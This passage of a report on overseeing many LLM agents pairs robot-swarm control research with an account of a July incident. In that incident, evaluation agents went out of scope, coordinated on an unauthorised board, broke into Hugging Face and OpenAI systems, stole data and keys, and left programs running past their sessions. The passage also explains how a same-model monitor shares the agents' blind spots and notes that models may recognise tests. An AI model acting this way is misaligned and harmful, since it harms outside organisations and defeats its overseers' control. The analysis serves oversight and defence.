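Li and colleagues found little of this bias in a narrower task. Six models rated how much one another's transcripts of real use looked like tests, and the average rating was 0.50 within a model family and 0.52 across families. The two results are compatible because judging how good an answer is, or how bad an action was, leaves more room for the judge's own standards than the factual question of whether a transcript comes from a test. Neither study tested models on long records of misconduct by their own copies, so we don't know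 how large the bias was in July.

An ordinary accuracy test can greatly overstate how well a monitor will work when it runs on the same model as the agents. Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of forbidden actions as acceptable. An overseer plants forbidden actions at random in some transcripts, and a copy of the model catches 90% of them. But if the agents avoid every action they classify as forbidden, they will only commit violations from the 10% that the model misclassifies. A monitor that classifies actions in exactly the same way would approve all of these violations, despite catching 90% in the test.

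Real copies don't agree that perfectly, and agents also break rules knowingly. Many July agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so a copy should have been able to recognise those violations. Still, an overseer should test her monitor on real violations that people have identified, as well as on planted ones. A monitor from another developer would probably share somewhat fewer of the agents' blind spots.

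People can check a sample of the monitor's work, but they may need more than transcripts to understand why agents did something. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. This would allow the controlled reruns that were impossible after the July incident. However, as in any other test, a model placed in a reconstruction of the incident might recognise that it is being tested.

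## Stopping and correcting a population of agents

The sixth oversight lesson is that an overseer who notices trouble should let the group settle before acting. Researchers in human-swarm interaction, the study of how people control robot swarms, have found that an operator can do better by waiting before she gives another command. But in July, waiting would have given the agents time to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems.

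### How one person steers many robots

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes an operator's workload the way computer scientists describe an algorithm's running time, by how it grows with the number of robots, n. If the robots work independently and each needs the operator's attention in turn, the workload grows in proportion to n. If they have to cooperate but can't coordinate by themselves, as when several push one box, it grows faster than n. But if the robots coordinate themselves, the operator can mark an area on a map and send any number of them to search it with a single action.

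The survey describes four ways to control a whole swarm:

- Switch its behaviour. The operator broadcasts a command, such as "spread out" or "gather", and every robot starts running the program for it.
- Change a setting, such as the distance that robots keep from one another.
- Change the environment. The operator places a virtual beacon or virtual pheromone, which affects any robot that comes near it. In simulation, operators have controlled up to 50,000 robots with virtual pheromones.
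- Steer a few leaders and let their influence spread to the other robots.

In one comparison, untrained operators did better at a foraging task by broadcasting behaviours than by placing beacons. Operators had more control through leader robots when the other robots could recognise them, but leaders that couldn't be recognised worked better when the robots' sensors were very inaccurate.

An overseer of LLM agents could try similar methods, such as sending every agent a new instruction, cutting their budgets, clearing a shared store, or stopping an agent that coordinates others. Sending a new instruction is the least reliable of these. A robot's program determines how it responds to a heading command, whereas an LLM agent weighs an instruction against everything else it has read. The July agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, but they spent days looking for ways around that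 instruction. Ending the program that runs an agent stops it whether or not it would have obeyed an instruction.

### Why waiting can improve a command

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. The operator could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or switch on flocking rules that drew distant robots in and pushed crowded ones apart.

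Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount. Every two seconds it averaged its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense, so connected robots gradually aligned. Each new heading command brought the errors back. If each round of averaging removes a fifth of the remaining disagreement, about 1% is left after 40 seconds. If an operator sends a new heading every ten seconds, the disagreement never falls below about a third of its initial level.

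Each person did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was ten seconds old, so an operator saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delays but added a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
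| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots' sensing links hold the swarm together. When the delay made people wait, they gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of "neglect benevolence", the idea that leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can help it.

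The better-connected swarms did not find more targets, though. Operators with a delay found about three fewer than those without one, probably because they were acting on old information. With the predictive display, they did about as well as with no delay. Kolling and colleagues later summarised the team's work as showing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. These averages don't support that summary, because the operators who gave the most commands also found the most targets.

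Mathematics provides a clearer argument for waiting. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm to calculate the best time to send a command. A simple example shows how waiting can save time. Suppose a swarm covers the remaining distance to its goal at a rate of 10% per second, so it slows down as it gets closer. It has just set off for a point ten metres away when the operator decides she wants it at five metres instead.

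If she sends the new command at once, the remaining distance after t seconds is 5e^(−0.1t) metres, and the swarm takes about 39 seconds to get within ten centimetres of the new goal. If she waits, the swarm keeps moving toward the ten-metre point and has covered 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)) metres after t seconds. It passes the five-metre point after about seven seconds, still moving fast. If she sends the command then, the swarm is already at the new goal.

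Operators can get better at timing their commands with practice. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people choose when to tell a swarm to change from one shape to another. The participants learned to approximate the best time, and did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were converging on.

### Settling into the wrong state

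In these examples, waiting helps because the operator knows roughly where the swarm is heading. The simulated robots could only average their headings and follow their flocking rules, so the differences between their headings had to shrink as long as they stayed connected. The lesson depends on disturbances dying down, which was part of the swarm's design.

A population of LLM agents can settle too, but perhaps into a state that nobody chose. By the afternoon of 11 July, over 90% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues followed had joined the attack, an agreement that an overseer would have wanted to prevent. The same agents could correct some of their own mistakes, such as false theories about why their environments restarted, but those mistakes hindered the agents' work, whereas the attack seemed to help it.

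The attack also moved quickly. Participation was climbing steeply by 06:00 UTC, and at around 16:00 JAN183411 ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines. By early the next morning, agents had obtained private database records and code repositories and shared them on the board. An overseer who noticed the rise at 06:00 and gave the group until evening to settle would have missed the ten hours in which she could still have kept the agents from running code there. The copying of a private database can't be undone, whereas a scattered flock can regroup.

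The overseer of hosted agents can often suspend them instead of waiting. An agent's memory is mostly stored text, so its operator can freeze the agent between two steps and resume it later from the same point, whereas a flying robot uses up its battery while the operator thinks. If an overseer suspends the whole population for an hour after every alarm and gets one false alarm a week, the false alarms take up about 0.6% of the population's running time. Interrupting some tasks will do more harm, for instance if an agent is halfway through moving a customer's data. Waiting is still sensible when a disturbance is harmless and easy to reverse, such as two agents repeatedly reformatting each other's draft.

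### What stopped the July agents and what did not

OpenAI first intervened before the attack, when it paused some evaluations and replaced the overloaded package store on 6 July, erasing the old board. The first new runs in Wijk and colleagues' records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

The wipe removed the messages, but agents could still write to the store and still had reasons to. The wipe may have slowed them down, since the new agents had to work without their predecessors' notes, but there is no untouched store for comparison. The effects of OpenAI's security fixes lasted longer. Agents had first gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, and after the fixes they did not regain it until near the end of the period the investigators studied, about a week later.

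On 10 July, Hugging Face's own defences also hindered the agents, rejecting some as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. This did not end the activity. Agents started looking for workarounds, and the computing environment they had hijacked at Modal gave them another route to the site.

The largest interruption came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents on the board stopped running at once. They came from two batches started at different times. GPT-5.6 Sol had identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all 11 had stopped by early that morning.

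Nobody has established why the agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing a shared time when their budgets would run out. They did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. The cause could have been a deliberate shutdown, a time limit or a technical fault, so the event isn't evidence that an overseer noticed the attack and stopped it.

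Activity on the board then fell sharply, but this is weak evidence that removing the coordinators was enough to disable the group, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, and the investigators think this contributed to the decline. To isolate the effect of removing the coordinators, someone would have to stop only those 11 agents and leave the rest running.

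New coordinators could also take over. By the morning of 13 July, about 30 hours after the mass stop, an agent called CDA23 was helping to direct a growing effort to break into OpenAI's own package store. CDA23 introduced digital signatures to the board, and it probably also coordinated what remained of the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July and asked Modal to remove them from the hijacked environment. This was the clearest success of the sequence, as the last meaningful attack on the company took place that day. It did not require the agents' cooperation, because their stolen keys stopped working. One agent told the board that its line of work was dead. Another got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance, and decided to wait.

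The lockout protected Hugging Face, but the population stayed active elsewhere. Agents then compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator rights on the machines that ran the package store. Later agents also found the board and adopted its signing method. The part of the store that held the board was still gaining entries on 19 July.

### Why hosted agents can be easier to stop than robots

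The mass stop on 12 July shows that a large number of agents can stop at the same time, whatever caused it. The organisation that hosts the agents controls the computers they need, so it can stop them without finding each one. Robots may be out of radio contact when their operator wants to stop them. Kolling and colleagues give the example of underwater gliders, which can receive messages only when they surface.

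If a few coordinators hold much of the influence, as they did at times in July, an overseer may also be able to change what the group does by acting on those coordinators. Agents on the board often respected a "hold", a request to leave something alone. Until 13 July anyone could post under another agent's name, so an overseer could have posted a hold that seemed to come from a coordinator such as JAN183411. Nobody is known to have tried this, and agents sometimes ignored each other's holds.

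Digital signatures would have made the trick much harder. Wijk and colleagues believe that CDA23 introduced them largely so that agents could prove who had issued a hold, a veto or an order to proceed.

A central stop can also lose useful work. The agents that stopped on 12 July probably had no chance to submit their work, so OpenAI would have lost the results of days of testing, including those from any agents in those batches that were still working honestly. Suspending agents avoids some of this loss if the overseer can later tell which ones are safe to resume.

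### What remains after an agent stops

Notes can remain after the agent that wrote them is gone. In July, when an agent's environment reset, its memory returned to an earlier state but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Others began to save backups of their notes on the board so that they could recover them after a reset. If an overseer restarts an agent to clear a bad idea from its memory, the agent may read the idea again within minutes.

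Programs can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. The July agents that left a program behind to watch the scorer were counting on this. In another case, an agent's transcript broke off, and a program the agent had started posted to the board about three and a half hours later. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the agent was still running and that the end of its transcript is missing, but they can't rule out that the program had outlived the agent. To be safe, an overseer has to shut down both the loop that calls the model and the whole environment in which the agent worked.

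Agents are also easy to replace. A robot operator has a limited number of machines, and each one eventually needs charging. An LLM population has no such natural limit, and software may automatically start new agents to replace any that fail. In July, people at OpenAI added new agents themselves, launching further batches while the board was active. The overseer therefore has to stop new launches before ending the agents already running.

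An operator cannot control activity that has reached other organisations. OpenAI could end its own agents, but it could not cancel Hugging Face's login keys or close an environment that another customer rented from Modal. If an agent has left a program running on someone else's server, that program may continue after every agent has stopped. An organisation that runs many agents with internet access needs to know in advance whom to call at the companies its agents could reach.

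The software company from the earlier example would face a small version of the same problem. Shutting down the billing agent would not make the other agents resume the test it told them to skip. The company would have to remove the note, correct the documentation that repeats it, and run the test on every change made since the note appeared. It should keep a copy of the note where agents can't read it, because the note is the best evidence of what went wrong.

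### Correcting every copy at once

Stopping agents does not change the base model, so the next batch may behave the same way. Retraining the model can change that behavior, and a successful correction reaches every copy that runs on the new version. Engineers can update a robot swarm in a similar way. Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of 112 robots in which one robot received new software and broadcast it to the rest.

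Ajeya Cotra, one of the three July investigators, thinks developers have to change what their models are motivated to do. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on securing the test environment a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if they have the same motivations. The return of the message board two days after the wipe supports her argument. The lockout at Hugging Face shows that security can still end a particular attack, which gives developers time for a slower correction.

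Retraining corrects only the model being retrained, and the July agents ran on two models. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and similar boards have turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. A faulty correction would also reach every copy of the model. The developer has to test the new version before relying on it, and a model that recognises the test may appear to have improved more than it has.

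OpenAI went further with the research model behind most of the attack, deactivating and encrypting it and restricting researchers' access. No new copies can run while those restrictions hold. The model's tendencies might still persist in other models if developers trained them on its output, a possibility that Wijk and colleagues did not investigate.

The pause in early July only delayed some of OpenAI's evaluations by a few days, but deactivating the research model removed the best subject for studying why the agents behaved as they did and for testing whether a change in training would have prevented it.
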